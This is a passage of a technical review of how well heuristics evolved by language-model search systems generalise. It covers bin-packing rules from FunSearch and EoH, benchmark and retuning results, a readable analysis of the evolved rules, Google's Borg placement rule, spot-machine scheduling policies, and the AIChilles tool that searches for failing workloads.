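Any single average also depends on how it weights the collections. If every list counts equally, the randomly generated collection gets 63% of the weight. Weighting the collections equally instead makes one list in the ten-list collection count as much as 384 randomly generated ones. Sim and colleagues also report results for each collection separately, which avoids the problem.

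### Results on the benchmark suite

Best-Fit came first, with an average excess of 5.85%, and the FunSearch uniform rule came second. The FunSearch Weibull rule came last, at 113.21%. It saves about 3% of the bins on the kind of list it evolved for, but needs roughly twice as many as Best-Fit on the suite.

None of the five classical rules could have done so badly. First-Fit, Best-Fit, Worst-Fit and Almost Worst-Fit open a new bin only when an item fits in no open bin, so they use at most about twice the minimum number of bins. A similar argument covers Next-Fit. The FunSearch Weibull rule has no such guarantee, because it can open a new bin while older ones still have room.

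List length probably explains part of the failure, since a fixed waste of a dozen or more bins is a large share of the total on short lists. But the rule had the highest average excess in every collection, including the one with a million items per list, where a dozen bins would make no visible difference. Item sizes in that collection also follow a Weibull distribution, but with different parameters.

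The other evolved rules had mixed results:

- The FunSearch uniform rule was close to Best-Fit on most collections, but its best result was a tie for first place with three classical rules on one of them.
- FunSearch's second uniform rule was the outright winner on a collection of 720 lists with capacities from 100 to 150, yet it finished eighth overall.
- The code-only rule finished fourth overall and was the best rule on the million-item Weibull lists.
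- The EoH rule never had the lowest average excess on any collection.

The code-only rule therefore beat the EoH rule, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found. Sim and colleagues point out the contradiction but don't resolve it. One possible explanation is the mismatch between the code-only rule's printed code and its reported failures.

Comparing a rule's results across collections helps show whether it works on many kinds of input or only a few. Best-Fit won 92% of the lists in its median collection, the code-only rule 50% and First-Fit 18%. The FunSearch Weibull rule's average excess had the worst median and a very wide spread across collections, and the rule won only one list in the suite. A rule with a good average but a wide spread would still be risky for someone whose lists resemble a collection on which it does badly.

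*RAISE* (2026) separately tested the EoH rule on lists of 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 items. The rule easily beats Best-Fit at these lengths when item sizes follow a Weibull distribution, so list length is a less likely explanation for failure here. On uniform sizes, the EoH rule wasted 5.18% and Best-Fit 1.72%. On normally distributed sizes, the EoH rule wasted 6.31% and Best-Fit 2.80%. These gaps of about 3.5 percentage points are much smaller than the FunSearch Weibull rule's losses. A rule from another search system, ReEvo, did slightly worse than the EoH rule on both distributions. These comparisons come from the developers of a rival method, which trains rules against hard instances, but the results agree with the benchmark.

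### Retuning the constants

Evolved rules contain numbers generated by the language model, such as the thresholds in the FunSearch uniform rule. If a rule does poorly on other lists only because these numbers don't suit them, adjusting the numbers might improve it. Sim and colleagues tried this with irace, a standard tool for tuning algorithms, giving it 5,000 evaluations per rule. For each rule, they generated five new lists from the distribution used to evolve it. For the code-only rule, which has two constants, they tried every combination in a small range and found none better than the original.

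Tuning made the FunSearch uniform rule worse on its own distribution:

| | OR1 | OR2 | OR3 | OR4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-Fit | 5.81% | 6.06% | 5.37% | 4.94% |
| FunSearch uniform rule, original | 5.30% | 4.19% | 3.11% | 2.47% |
| FunSearch uniform rule, retuned | 5.71% | 6.06% | 5.54% | 5.16% |

The retuned rule is about as good as Best-Fit, so retuning removed almost all of the search's improvement. The new constants may overfit the five tuning lists, or irace may have failed to find constants as good as the original ones even for those lists. Comparing the two versions on the tuning lists would show which explanation is right. If the retuned rule did better there, it had overfitted. The loss from retuning also grew with list length, from 0.4 percentage points on OR1 to 2.7 on OR4, so a test on short lists alone would have missed most of it.

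Retuning changed the other rules much less. On Weibull lists, the FunSearch Weibull rule improved from 3.66% to 3.52% at 1,000 items and got very slightly worse at 5,000 and 10,000. The EoH rule changed by at most 0.02 points.

Across the benchmark suite, the effect of tuning on average excess ranged from a 2.5% loss for the FunSearch uniform rule to a 0.9% gain for the FunSearch Weibull rule. Tuning didn't improve the EoH rule on any collection. Sim and colleagues suggest that the rules are too specialised for any amount of tuning to make them general. The experiment doesn't establish this, because all the tuning lists came from the original distributions. A fairer test would tune each rule on lists from the collection where it fails.

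Herrmann and Pallez chose the parameters of their own two-parameter rule separately for each distribution, and it then beat the classical and evolved rules on all the distributions they tried. So changing the parameters can adapt one simple rule to many distributions, though the same may not be true of the evolved rules.

Tuning can also happen during the search. *In-the-loop Hyper-Parameter Optimization for LLM-Based Automated Design of Heuristics* (van Stein, Vermetten and Bäck, 2024) used a tuning program to adjust the constants of every candidate, so that the language model could be used mainly to design the structure of the code. For bin packing, it too used five Weibull lists of 5,000 items. The method made faster progress per language-model query, but its final rules scored worse than EoH's. Tuning every candidate also gives the search another way to fit the same five lists.

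### Mapping where each rule wins

A table of averages shows which collections suit a rule but not what those lists have in common. Instance space analysis addresses this by placing lists on a two-dimensional map according to their features. Sim and colleagues built theirs as follows:

1. For each rule, an evolutionary search rearranged the items in random lists until that rule used fewer bins than any of the other nine. They repeated this until they had 100 such lists per rule. They found none for Next-Fit, which left 900 lists.
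2. They treated each list as a time series and calculated 209 features that describe its sequence of sizes.
3. An automatic selection procedure kept ten of the features.
4. A projection reduced the ten features to two coordinates, chosen so that both the features and the rules' performance change as steadily as possible across the map.

The lists on which evolved rules perform best mostly lie in different areas from those on which classical rules do, with some overlap in the middle. Rules evolved on Weibull lists perform best in a different region from those evolved on uniform lists, and each of the three Weibull-evolved rules has its own area. The FunSearch uniform rule shares a region with Best-Fit, which fits their similar results on the suite.

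The map shows where a rule can win, but not how often. Every rule on it has exactly 100 lists because the search continued until it found that many. The FunSearch Weibull rule therefore has as many lists as Best-Fit, though it won only one of the 6,064 benchmark lists. The map also covers a limited range of inputs, since all item sizes came from the uniform distribution between 20 and 100.

Sim and colleagues tested each rule outside its own region by running it on the 800 lists made for the other rules and on the benchmark lists it had not won. They counted how often it came within 1% of the winning number of bins.

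| Rule | Within 1% on the evolved lists | Within 1% on the benchmark suite |
|---|---|---|
| Best-Fit | 12% | 40% |
| First-Fit | 9% | 20% |
| FunSearch uniform rule | 20% | 30% |
| FunSearch second uniform rule | 28% | 27% |
| Code-only rule | 10% | 13% |
| EoH rule | 1% | 1.3% |
| FunSearch Weibull rule | 0% | 0.07% |

FunSearch's second uniform rule ranks first on the evolved lists, although it ranked eighth on the suite by average excess. Sim and colleagues attribute this to the item sizes. The evolved lists all draw sizes from the distribution used to evolve this rule, while sizes on the suite vary widely, so the rule seems to generalise within that distribution but not beyond it.

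Two other differences between the tests probably contribute. One is the switch to average excess, which counts the size of a rule's worst failures. This explains much of the second uniform rule's fall from first place to eighth, since on the suite it came third, ahead of First-Fit, by the share of lists within 1%. The other is that the evolved lists put Best-Fit at a disadvantage. Each of the 800 lists in that test exists because some other rule beat Best-Fit on it, whereas Best-Fit wins most of the suite's lists outright.

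Looser thresholds distinguish small failures from large ones. On the evolved lists, Best-Fit and both FunSearch uniform rules were always within 5% of the winner. The EoH rule was within 10% of the winner on 83% of the lists, but the FunSearch Weibull rule was that close on only 6%.

### Whether specialists should face this test

Defenders of a specialised rule can object that the suite tests it on inputs it was never meant for. Romera-Paredes and colleagues reported gains on particular distributions and claimed that the uniform rule generalises across problem sizes, as it did on the longer OR lists. Poor results on unrelated collections don't contradict either statement. Sim and colleagues accept that there will always be a trade-off between specialised and general rules, but argue that finding a rule with a language model is expensive, so its gains on a small class of lists have to justify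 the expense.

They cite an estimate of $800 to $1,400 and 250 to 500 kWh for a FunSearch experiment. Romera-Paredes and colleagues gave this estimate for a mathematical search that generated two million programs, not for bin packing. The cost has also fallen a lot since then, and *GigaEvo* needed only about 200 language-model calls for its packing search.

The existence of a cheaper alternative is now a stronger argument against evolved specialized rules than their absolute cost. Herrmann and Pallez ran all their experiments, including tuning their two-parameter rule, in a few minutes on a laptop. Their rule used 0.71% fewer bins than FunSearch's uniform rule on the uniform distribution, and 0.12% fewer than its Weibull rule on the Weibull distribution. They concede that it probably helped to know in advance that something better than Best-Fit existed, and they designed their rule after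 studying the evolved ones.

The objection also depends on how narrow the intended use is. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose Weibull sizes because these closely follow many real scheduling problems. A real workload is unlikely to have a shape of exactly 3 and a scale of exactly 45, so anyone who adopts the rule for scheduling needs it to work with somewhat different parameters. The rule came last on the million-item Weibull lists and also failed when Herrmann and Pallez changed the parameters, and these results count against it even if its users only pack items with Weibull sizes.

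## Finding out what a heuristic relies on

Tests like Sim and colleagues' benchmark of 12 collections show where a packing rule fails, but not why. Reading the rule can show why, and sometimes lets researchers predict a failure before testing.

Hyde (2010), in *A Genetic Programming Hyper-Heuristic Approach to Automated Packing*, gives a clear example. Genetic programming is an older kind of search that recombines and mutates formulas without a language model. Hyde used it on lists of items of size 10 to 89, with bins of capacity 150. One of the resulting rules scores each bin for an item of size *S*. If the bin already holds *F* units, the score (leaving out a constant) comes to

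*S/(S + F) + 150/(1 + gap)*

where the gap is the room that would be left after the item went in. The gap term favours tight fits. The term *S*/(*S* + *F*) favours new bins, because it equals 1 for an empty bin and less for any other.

The gap term determines where large items go. An item of 60 scores 5.3 in a bin that already holds another 60, and 2.6 in an empty bin. Small items leave such a wide gap that the term hardly matters. An item of 20 scores 1.9 in a bin that already holds another 20, and 2.1 in an empty bin. If every item is smaller than 30, the rule therefore gives each item its own bin. Hyde ran it on 2,400 items of size 10 to 29, and it used 2,400 bins where Best-Fit used 326. On new lists of the original kind, it used 835 bins and Best-Fit used 834, so tests on those lists did not reveal the problem.

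### The FunSearch uniform rule

The FunSearch uniform rule is easy to read in the same way. It packs items of size 20 to 100 into bins of capacity 150, and its code is a list of conditions on the gap:

| Gap left in the bin | Priority |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 to 21 | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

Herrmann and Pallez point out that the last two rows prevent the rule from ever choosing a bin with a priority below 0.99. An empty bin is always available, and its priority is 0.99 because even the largest item leaves a gap of 50 in it. So the rule places an item only where the fit is tight (a gap of at most 7) or loose (at least 22). When several bins offer only a loose fit, it picks the earliest, as First-Fit would. Deleting five of the code's six conditions for gaps of 8 to 21 would not change any placement.

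Take four items of sizes 90, 50, 60 and 100, in that order.

| Item | Best-Fit | Bins used | FunSearch uniform rule | Bins used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | bin 1 (60 left) | 1 | bin 1 (60 left) | 1 |
| 50 | bin 1 (10 left) | 1 | bin 2 (100 left) | 2 |
| 60 | bin 2 (90 left) | 2 | bin 1 (full) | 2 |
| 100 | bin 3 (50 left) | 3 | bin 2 (full) | 2 |

The two rules make different choices for the item of size 50. Putting it in bin 1 would leave a gap of 10, which has priority 0.95. A new bin has priority 0.99, so the FunSearch rule opens one.

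This helps because no item is smaller than 20, so the 10 units left in bin 1 after adding the 50 could never be used. Leaving the 50 out of bin 1 keeps it open for an item between 53 and 60, which would waste at most 7 units. Eight of the 81 possible sizes are in that range, so each new item has about a 10% chance of being suitable. The chance of getting at least one suitable item is 65% within the next 10 items and over 99% within the next 50.

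### When the rule stops working

Herrmann and Pallez attribute the rule's advantage to two conditions:

- **Few small items.** If items of size 5 or 10 were common, later items could fill a gap of 10, and there would be little reason to refuse it.
- **Many items in total.** Each half-empty bin is a cost until a suitable item arrives. If the list in the example had ended after two items, the FunSearch rule would have used two bins and Best-Fit one.

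The second condition would explain why Best-Fit does better on lists of fewer than about 90 items, while the FunSearch rule uses 2.0% fewer bins on lists of 500.

The two conditions aren't enough unless the item sizes also vary. If every item has size 70, two fit in a bin with 10 units to spare, but the rule doesn't allow that gap, so it puts each item in its own bin. It then uses twice as many bins as Best-Fit, however long the list is. The same happens when all the items share any single size from 65 to 71. Such lists are unusual, but a factory that cuts one product all day could easily produce one.

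The rule also depends on the units, because its thresholds of 7 and 21 are fixed numbers. Recording the same items in units half as large would make the capacity 300 and the smallest item 40. The rule would then accept gaps of 22 to 39, which are all too small to hold another item. Best-Fit makes the same placements in any units.

### List length in earlier searches

Burke, Hyde and colleagues studied the effect of list length well before FunSearch, in *The scalability of evolved on line bin packing heuristics* (2007). Hyde's thesis covers it in detail, using the same bin capacity and item sizes as FunSearch's uniform lists. Hyde evolved 30 rules on lists of 100 items, 30 on lists of 250 and 30 on lists of 500, then ran all 90 on 20 lists of 100,000 items. Best-Fit needed about 41,750 bins for each of these 20 lists.

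| Items per scored list | Where the rules overtake Best-Fit | Average bins saved at 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | by 100 items | 10 |
| 250 | about 125 items | 395 |
| 500 | between 200 and 250 items | 613 |

Rules evolved on longer lists start out further behind Best-Fit and finish further ahead. Hyde attributes this to the number of bins they keep open. A search on short lists eliminates rules that keep bins open for a good fit, because the list ends before this improves the result. The rules have no information about how far through a list they are, so each one favours keeping bins open to the same degree throughout. The search tunes that degree to the length of the lists used for scoring.

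The FunSearch uniform rule fits this pattern. FunSearch scored it on lists of 120 items, which were just long enough for it to overtake Best-Fit, so you can't tell from the scores that it starts out behind.

Hyde's results may also be explained by the number of items used in scoring. All three groups of rules were scored on 20 lists, so the rules evolved on 500-item lists were scored on five times as many items as those evolved on 100-item lists. *CHAMP* (Asta, Özcan and Parkes, 2016) avoided this problem by holding the total at 100,000 items, divided into 2,000 lists of 50, 100 lists of 1,000 or a single list of 100,000. Item sizes ranged from 1 to 9, and bins had a capacity of 9. The single long list produced the best rule for very long lists, and Best-Fit beat the evolved rules on lists of 50. *CHAMP* calls this the "horizon effect", and it implies that adding more short lists to the evaluator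 doesn't replace scoring on long ones.

### The FunSearch Weibull rule

The code of the FunSearch Weibull rule is only a few lines long, but nobody could read its behaviour off the page. For an item of size *s*, bins of capacity *c* and a bin with room *b*, it works in three steps:

1. It calculates *f* = (*b* − *c*)²/*s* + *b*²/*s*² + *b*²/*s*³ for every bin the item fits into. For most items, *f* is large for a nearly full bin and small for an emptier one.
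2. It makes *f* negative unless the item would fill the bin exactly.
3. It subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list.

If the code stopped after the second step, the rule would take a perfect fit when one existed and otherwise nearly always open a new bin. The third step changes this in a way that is hard to follow, because it makes a bin's priority depend on the bin before it. For example, with the usual bin capacity of 100 and an item of size 50, a bin with 80 units of room scores 31 if the previous bin has 55 units of room, but −5 if the previous bin has 90.

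Herrmann and Pallez noticed that the FunSearch rule's formula tends to favour emptier bins, as Worst-Fit does, so they packed 50,000 items with the rule and recorded where Worst-Fit would have put each one. When both rules used an open bin, they usually chose the same one. But the FunSearch rule often opened a new bin when Worst-Fit would have used an open one. In those cases, the gap that Worst-Fit would have left was usually below about 20.

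To a first approximation, the rule therefore puts an item in a bin that it fits exactly, if there is one. Otherwise, it puts the item in the emptiest open bin if that leaves a gap of more than about 20, and in a new bin if not. This is the uniform rule's strategy with a stricter definition of a tight fit, although no number near 20 appears in the code. Herrmann and Pallez say that the real rule departs noticeably from this approximation.

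Weibull sizes have no fixed minimum, so a bin with a gap below 20 can sometimes still take another item. But few items are that small. *Interpretability of LLM-evolved heuristics* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025), the slides of a talk given before the paper, gives the share of items smaller than 20 as 8.4%. The rule also needs many items, and on short lists it loses to Best-Fit by more than the uniform rule does.

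The formula also depends on the units. Multiplying every size by five makes the term (*b* − *c*)²/*s* five times as large but leaves *b*²/*s*² unchanged. Since (*b* − *c*)²/*s* is zero for an empty bin, the change disfavors partly full bins. This may be why the rule's waste roughly doubled when Liu and colleagues raised the capacity from 100 to 500.

### The EoH rule

The EoH rule scores each bin without looking at its neighbours. Herrmann and Pallez still find its formula hard to explain:

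*b/((e^g + 0.7) e^g) + (s/b)√g + (0.5 if b > 4s)*

Here *g* is the gap, *b* − *s*. But comparing an open bin's score with an empty bin's gives the thresholds directly. The exponential term is large only when the gap is 0 or 1. For wider gaps, the square-root term takes over, and it peaks when the bin's room is twice the item's size. With bins of capacity 100, the result for typical items is:

| Item size | Gaps accepted | Gaps refused |
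|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 to 1, or at least 13 | 2 to 12 |
| 40 | 0 to 1, or at least 27 | 2 to 26 |
| 60 | 0 to 1 | all others |

The EoH rule also accepts tight and loose fits and rejects those in between, but its upper threshold depends on the item's size. For items between a quarter and half of the capacity, the threshold is *s*²/(*c* − *s*). Multiplying the item size and capacity by the same factor multiplies this threshold by that factor too, which may help explain why the EoH rule handled larger capacities better than the FunSearch Weibull rule.

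### Replacing the evolved rules with two thresholds

Herrmann and Pallez turned the shared strategy into a rule with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b* (from here on, *b* is a threshold rather than a bin's room):

1. If the item fits some open bin with a gap of at most *a*, put it in the fullest such bin.
2. Otherwise, consider only the open bins where the gap would be at least *b*, and choose among them by First-Fit, Best-Fit or Worst-Fit.
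3. If there are none, open a new bin.

They chose the thresholds separately for each distribution, by trying many combinations and keeping the best.

| | Uniform sizes, capacity 150 | Weibull sizes, capacity 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | *a* = 5, *b* = 24 | *a* = 1, *b* = 21 |
| Choice among loose fits | First-Fit | Worst-Fit |
| Bins saved against Best-Fit | 2.71% | 3.39% |
| Bins saved against FunSearch's rule | 0.71% | 0.12% |
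| Bins saved against the EoH rule | not reported | 0.15% |

They appear to have picked the thresholds and measured the savings on the same lists, which would make the savings look slightly larger than they are. This effect should be small because there were 1,000 lists and only two whole numbers to choose, but the 0.12% margin is also small. Several neighbouring pairs of thresholds did about as well as the best pair, so the result doesn't depend on an exact setting.

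The thresholds can also be explained by the item sizes. A *b* of 24 is just above the smallest uniform item. In the earlier slides, Herrmann and Pallez set the thresholds without any search, using *x*/3 for *a* and *x* + 1 for *b*, where *x* is the size of the smallest item. For *x* = 20 this gives about 7 and 21, almost exactly the numbers in the FunSearch uniform rule. Someone with a different workload can therefore reset the thresholds, which is much harder to do with the formula in the FunSearch Weibull rule.

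The two-threshold rule shares the evolved rules' weakness on short lists. Herrmann and Pallez state that it can use up to *c*/(*c* − *b*) times as many bins as the optimum, which is 150/126, or about 1.19, for *c* = 150 and *b* = 24. They consider a list in which every item is smaller than *b*. The rule stops filling each bin when about *b* units are left, while an optimal packing uses nearly all the space. With items of size 20, for example, the rule puts six in each bin, although seven would fit.

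The two-threshold rule can do worse than 1.19. On a list made up entirely of 70s, it uses twice the optimum because, like the FunSearch rule, it won't put two in a bin, which would leave a gap of 10. The two-threshold rule opens a new bin for an item only if every open bin has less room than the item's size plus *b*. Any two bins therefore hold more than *c* − *b* units between them, so the number of bins can't be much more than 2*c*/(*c* − *b*) times the optimum, or about 2.4 times with these settings.

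### The dispute over interpretability

Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch's programs tend to be interpretable, but Herrmann and Pallez dispute this for bin packing. Part of the disagreement is over what "interpretable" means. Romera-Paredes and colleagues mean that the programs are "clearly easier to read and understand compared to a list of numbers". Herrmann and Pallez use a stricter definition, under which a user must be able to predict a method's results correctly and efficiently.

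All the packing rules are interpretable by the looser definition, since each is a few lines of code. The uniform rule comes close to meeting the stricter definition, but the Weibull rule fails it. Herrmann and Pallez found the Weibull rule's threshold only by watching what the rule did, which they could have done without seeing its code. Anyone deciding whether to trust a rule on new inputs needs the stricter kind of interpretability, because they need to know what the rule will do on those inputs.

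Romera-Paredes and colleagues correctly described the rules' general strategy, but not the conditions under which it works. Their best evidence for interpretability comes from a different problem, a search related to cap sets. They noticed from a program's code that it treated certain coordinates symmetrically, then searched only for symmetric solutions and raised a lower bound from 2.2184 to 2.2202. Herrmann and Pallez's analysis of packing rules doesn't affect that result.

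In their July 2025 slides, Herrmann and Pallez concluded that the evolved rules are "indeed (not that easily ?) interpretable" with help from human experts. In their October paper, they called the rules largely opaque even to experts.

### The dispute over discovery

Herrmann and Pallez also object to the word "discovery", since they believe nobody had studied these distributions before. They know of no earlier work on uniform item sizes with a minimum above zero, although Romera-Paredes and colleagues had called the distributions "well-studied".

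Earlier work on the uniform distribution supports Romera-Paredes and colleagues on this point, but also makes their rule look less new. One of Hyde's evolved rules, from 2010, gives low scores to gaps around 20 and higher scores on either side. The rule used about 40,570 bins for 100,000 items, 2.8% fewer than Best-Fit. Hyde suggests that the low scores around 20 arose because no item was smaller than 20.

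*Policy Matrix Evolution for Generation of Heuristics* (Özcan and Parkes, 2011) illustrates the principle with a simple bin-packing example in which bins have capacity 6 and every item has size 2 or 3. Putting a 2 with a 3 leaves one unit of space that no item can fill, whereas three 2s or two 3s fill a bin exactly. Best-Fit mixes the sizes and fills bins to 92% on average, while a rule that never mixes them fills bins almost perfectly on long lists.

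Asta and colleagues later applied the same method to FunSearch's exact uniform case. They gave every combination of item size and remaining room its own score, about 5,800 scores, and used a genetic algorithm to set them. On lists of 100,000 items, the resulting rule filled bins to 97.88%, compared with 95.82% for Best-Fit, so it used about 2.1% fewer bins. Their best tables of scores looked irregular, so they doubted that a neat formula could do as well, but they didn't rule it out. Herrmann and Pallez's two thresholds save at least as much, although the two teams used different lists.

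Herrmann and Pallez concede that it may have helped to know a better rule existed. They also acknowledge that their work fits the process Romera-Paredes and colleagues had proposed, in which a search suggests a program and researchers study it for ideas. The two-threshold rule came directly from simplifying the FunSearch uniform rule, which is good evidence that an evolved rule can be a useful starting point for researchers even if it overfits and the idea behind it isn't new.

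## Checking schedulers and placement rules fitted to recorded workloads

Schedulers are harder to check for overfitting than packing rules, which anyone can rerun on a thousand newly generated lists of items. Evaluators for schedulers usually replay traces, which are recordings of a real system's past workload, so the test data is limited to what that system actually ran.

### Problems specific to traces

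Traces from the same period share events. If a cloud provider runs short of machines for a week, every trace that covers that region and week shows the shortage, and a scheduler that happens to handle it well looks good on all of them. Suppose a scheduler's lead over the standard one has correlation ρ between any two traces. Then *N* traces reveal only as much about its average lead as

*N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)*

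independent traces would. With 106 traces and a correlation of 0.1, that is about nine. More traces from the same period can't raise the figure above 1/ρ, which is ten. Hoeffding's inequality and the σ/√*N* rule both assume independent instances, so if you apply them to the raw number of traces, the margins come out too narrow.

Holding out a random share of the traces doesn't fix this, because the held-out traces contain the same shortage. Splitting by date does better.

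Future workloads also differ from recorded ones, since customers, hardware and prices change. Some traces don't match real use even when they are new. For example, one evaluator in *Let the Barbarians In* tests how well a program spreads a language model's work across processors. It models changes in load using two datasets, one of chatbot conversations and one of school maths problems, but a commercial service would receive a much wider mix.

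A third problem is that the simulator replaying the trace leaves out some overheads. In the same paper, the simulator for ordering database transactions treats every operation as taking one unit of time. The score depends on how long the finished schedule takes to run and excludes the time taken to compute it. This matters little when comparing human designs that are all fast, but a search can produce a program that takes a hundred times as long to compute a schedule, with no effect on its score. *Let the Barbarians In* makes the related point that how faithful a simulator needs to be depends on which solutions the search might explore, as well as on the system being simulated.

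A trace records what users did under the old scheduler. If a new scheduler finishes jobs sooner, users may submit more of them, and a replay of the trace can't show that.

### The Borg rule

The best evidence that a rule fitted to recorded workloads can also work on new ones comes from Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Each job needs some processor capacity (CPU) and memory. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if half of its CPU is idle, and engineers call that idle CPU stranded. Novikov and colleagues treated this assignment as online bin packing with two sizes per item, and used an early version of AlphaEvolve to improve Borg's rule for ranking machines.

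Suppose a job would take a share *c* of a machine's free CPU and a share *m* of its free memory. The evolved rule gives the machine the score

*−(c + m + m/c + c/m)*

and Borg, which also weighs other objectives, favours the machine with the highest score. For a job that needs 2 CPUs and 4 GB of memory, three machines compare as follows:

| Free on the machine | *c* | *m* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
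| 10 CPUs, 20 GB | 0.2 | 0.2 | −2.4 |
| 2 CPUs, 4 GB | 1 | 1 | −4.0 |
| 4 CPUs, 40 GB | 0.5 | 0.1 | −5.8 |

The terms *m/c* and *c/m* penalise imbalance. Their sum is smallest when the two shares are equal, because the job then leaves the machine's free CPU and free memory in the same proportion as before. On the third machine, the job would use half of the free CPU but only a tenth of the free memory, the kind of imbalance that strands memory. The terms *c* and *m* favour machines with plenty of room, so the rule ranks the roomy first machine above the second, which the job would fill exactly, whereas Best-Fit would rank the second above the first.

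This rule is much easier to read than the FunSearch Weibull rule, and changing the units doesn't affect it because it uses only shares.

Novikov and colleagues describe four stages of testing:

1. AlphaEvolve started from the rule already in production. A simulator scored each candidate on historical snapshots of workloads and capacity from across Google's data centres.
2. The researchers tested the evolved rule on an unseen set of recent workloads and capacity, where it beat the production rule.
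3. Google switched all of its data centres to the new rule.
4. Measurements after the switch agreed with the simulator. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources that would otherwise be stranded.

In May 2025, Novikov and colleagues reported that the rule had been in production for over a year.

Running the rule in production avoids most of the problems with traces. The workloads arrived after the search had ended, and the real machines had all the overheads that the simulator left out. The rule is also meant only for Google's own workloads, so nobody has to extrapolate from them to others.

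Outsiders can't check the size of the gain. The published account doesn't give the number of snapshots, the gain on the scored or unseen workloads, or the time between the two sets. If several candidates were tested on the unseen workloads before one passed, those workloads served partly as a validation set. It also isn't clear how Google measured the 0.7%. Google switched every data centre, so a before-and-after comparison would include the effect of anything else that changed, unless some machines kept the old rule for a while. An average can also hide data centres where the new rule does worse.

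The account doesn't compare the rule with simple alternatives either, such as a formula that penalises only imbalance. Herrmann and Pallez's two-threshold rule beat FunSearch's packing rules, so a simpler formula might do as well here. The code is public, and anyone with a large cluster could try the rule on their own traces, though Google hasn't claimed that it works on other clusters.

### Spot machines and deadlines

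Cloud providers sell spare capacity as "spot" machines, which cost 60% to 90% less than ordinary ones but can become unavailable at any moment. Each interruption delays the job, because it has to be set up again on another machine. The Can't Be Late problem is to find a policy that finishes a job by its deadline as cheaply as possible. Its traces record when spot machines were available.

The best published human policy is Uniform Progress. A job that needs 40 hours of computing and is due in 50 should complete 0.8 hours of work per hour. If the job falls behind that pace, the policy runs it on a spot machine if one is available and on a full-price machine otherwise. If the job is on schedule, the policy usually uses a spot machine when one is available and waits when none is. Its weakness is that it takes every available spot machine, including ones that become unavailable before the job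 has finished setting up.

The best evolved policy in *Let the Barbarians In* uses the history of spot machine availability to measure how long the machines have tended to last and whether availability is rising or falling. It waits longer when the outlook is good, which assumes that the near future will resemble the recent past. If it runs out of spare time before the deadline, it switches to a full-price machine regardless of that history. A change in availability patterns should therefore mostly raise costs rather than cause missed deadlines, although the evaluator checked the deadlines only on the recorded traces.

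The paper's main result, that this policy costs 6% less than Uniform Progress on average, comes from the best of six combinations of search system and language model. The table gives each combination's average cost over three runs. Uniform Progress scores 101.7, and lower is better.

| Search system | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 99.1 | 95.7 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 107.2 | 105.0 |
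| OpenEvolve | 112.7 | 107.4 |

Four of the six combinations did worse than the human policy on average. Perhaps those searches were too short, at 100 rounds each. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, the earlier version of the paper, OpenEvolve ran for 400 rounds with different models and beat Uniform Progress by 7%. Overfitting could also explain the poor results, but checking this would require scores on the traces used for the search, which the comparison doesn't include.

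It is somewhat unclear how much of the 6% comes from unseen traces. The search used a 30% sample of the traces for each configuration of region, hardware and job. An appendix describes the other 70% as a test set, but the main text says the final results are for "the full evaluation set". If that set includes the 30%, the 6% was partly measured on traces used in the search. Neither version of the paper mentions a split by date.

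Both versions warn that searching on a single availability pattern produced policies that did worse on other workloads, and the later one adds that diverse traces reduced the problem. The later version cites an appendix for this finding, which would be direct evidence of overfitting to a trace, but the appendix reports a different experiment. The researchers ran the search on 3% of the training traces and on all of them, then plotted the savings of a simple greedy policy, Uniform Progress and the evolved policy. The curves had similar shapes in both cases, and the policies ranked in the same order. The appendix doesn't state the savings as numbers.

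The warning and the appendix can both be right. A 3% sample may still contain many different patterns, so the appendix mainly tests sampling error, whereas searching on a single pattern tests distribution shift. The appendix therefore doesn't support the warning and, if anything, suggests that a few varied traces can be enough to find a good policy for this problem.

A second experiment on the same problem does come with numbers. The researchers varied how much the search was told about each candidate's results:

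| Feedback to the search | Cost reduction |
|---|---|
| Average cost only | 7.7% |
| Results for the five worst scenarios | 13.0% |
| Detailed results for every trace | 10.2% |

They conclude that too much detail can lead to overfitting. That fits the theory that more feedback lets a search fit its scored instances more closely. But the same pattern could appear if the language model made worse use of a long, cluttered prompt. Comparing each policy's scores on training and test traces would distinguish the two explanations. Detailed feedback still beat the average alone, so its benefit outweighed any harm.

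### Searching for workloads where the evolved program loses

Replaying more traces can only reveal failures that the traces happen to contain. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AICHILLES*, took the opposite approach and built a tool, AIChilles, that looks for failures deliberately. It takes a human-written program and its evolved replacement, and searches for valid workloads on which the replacement does worse. It looks for four types of weakness:

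- **Correctness:** the evolved program crashes or returns an invalid answer, and the human program doesn't.
- **Time:** the evolved program takes longer by more than a set factor.
- **Memory:** its peak memory use is higher by more than a set factor.
- **Quality:** its answer scores lower.

AIChilles must first determine which workloads are valid. A conventional parser collects constants and default values from the evaluator's code, and a language model infers the permitted ranges and the constraints between them. In a task that places language models on processors, for example, each model must be small enough to fit on one processor. AIChilles then runs the human-written program on sample workloads and revises the ranges if the program fails. When Zhou and colleagues left the whole job to a language model, the number of parameters it found varied widely between runs.

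Next, AIChilles runs a separate search for each of the four types of weakness, because a single search tended to find one crash and then keep producing variations of it. In each search, a language model alters a workload, AIChilles runs both programs on it, and workloads with a larger gap between the programs become starting points for further changes. To encourage variety, AIChilles records how often each line of the evolved program runs and favours workloads that produce a new pattern.

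Finally, AIChilles groups the failures by the function in which the program did most of its work. Each group counts as one weakness, and a language model writes a short explanation of its cause. Running the two programs establishes that a weakness exists, so a wrong explanation doesn't invalidate it. The number of weaknesses is less certain, because one function can contain two separate faults and the counts of time and memory weaknesses depend on the factors chosen.

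Zhou and colleagues tested 30 programs. They used three search systems (OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve and Engram), two language models (GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6) and five tasks, and took the highest-scoring program from each combination. The tasks were ordering database transactions, balancing load between the parts of a language model, sending data between clouds, reordering tables to speed up queries, and placing models on processors. AIChilles found 49 weaknesses:

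| Type | Weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Time | 25 |
| Memory | 11 |
| Correctness | 7 |
| Quality | 6 |

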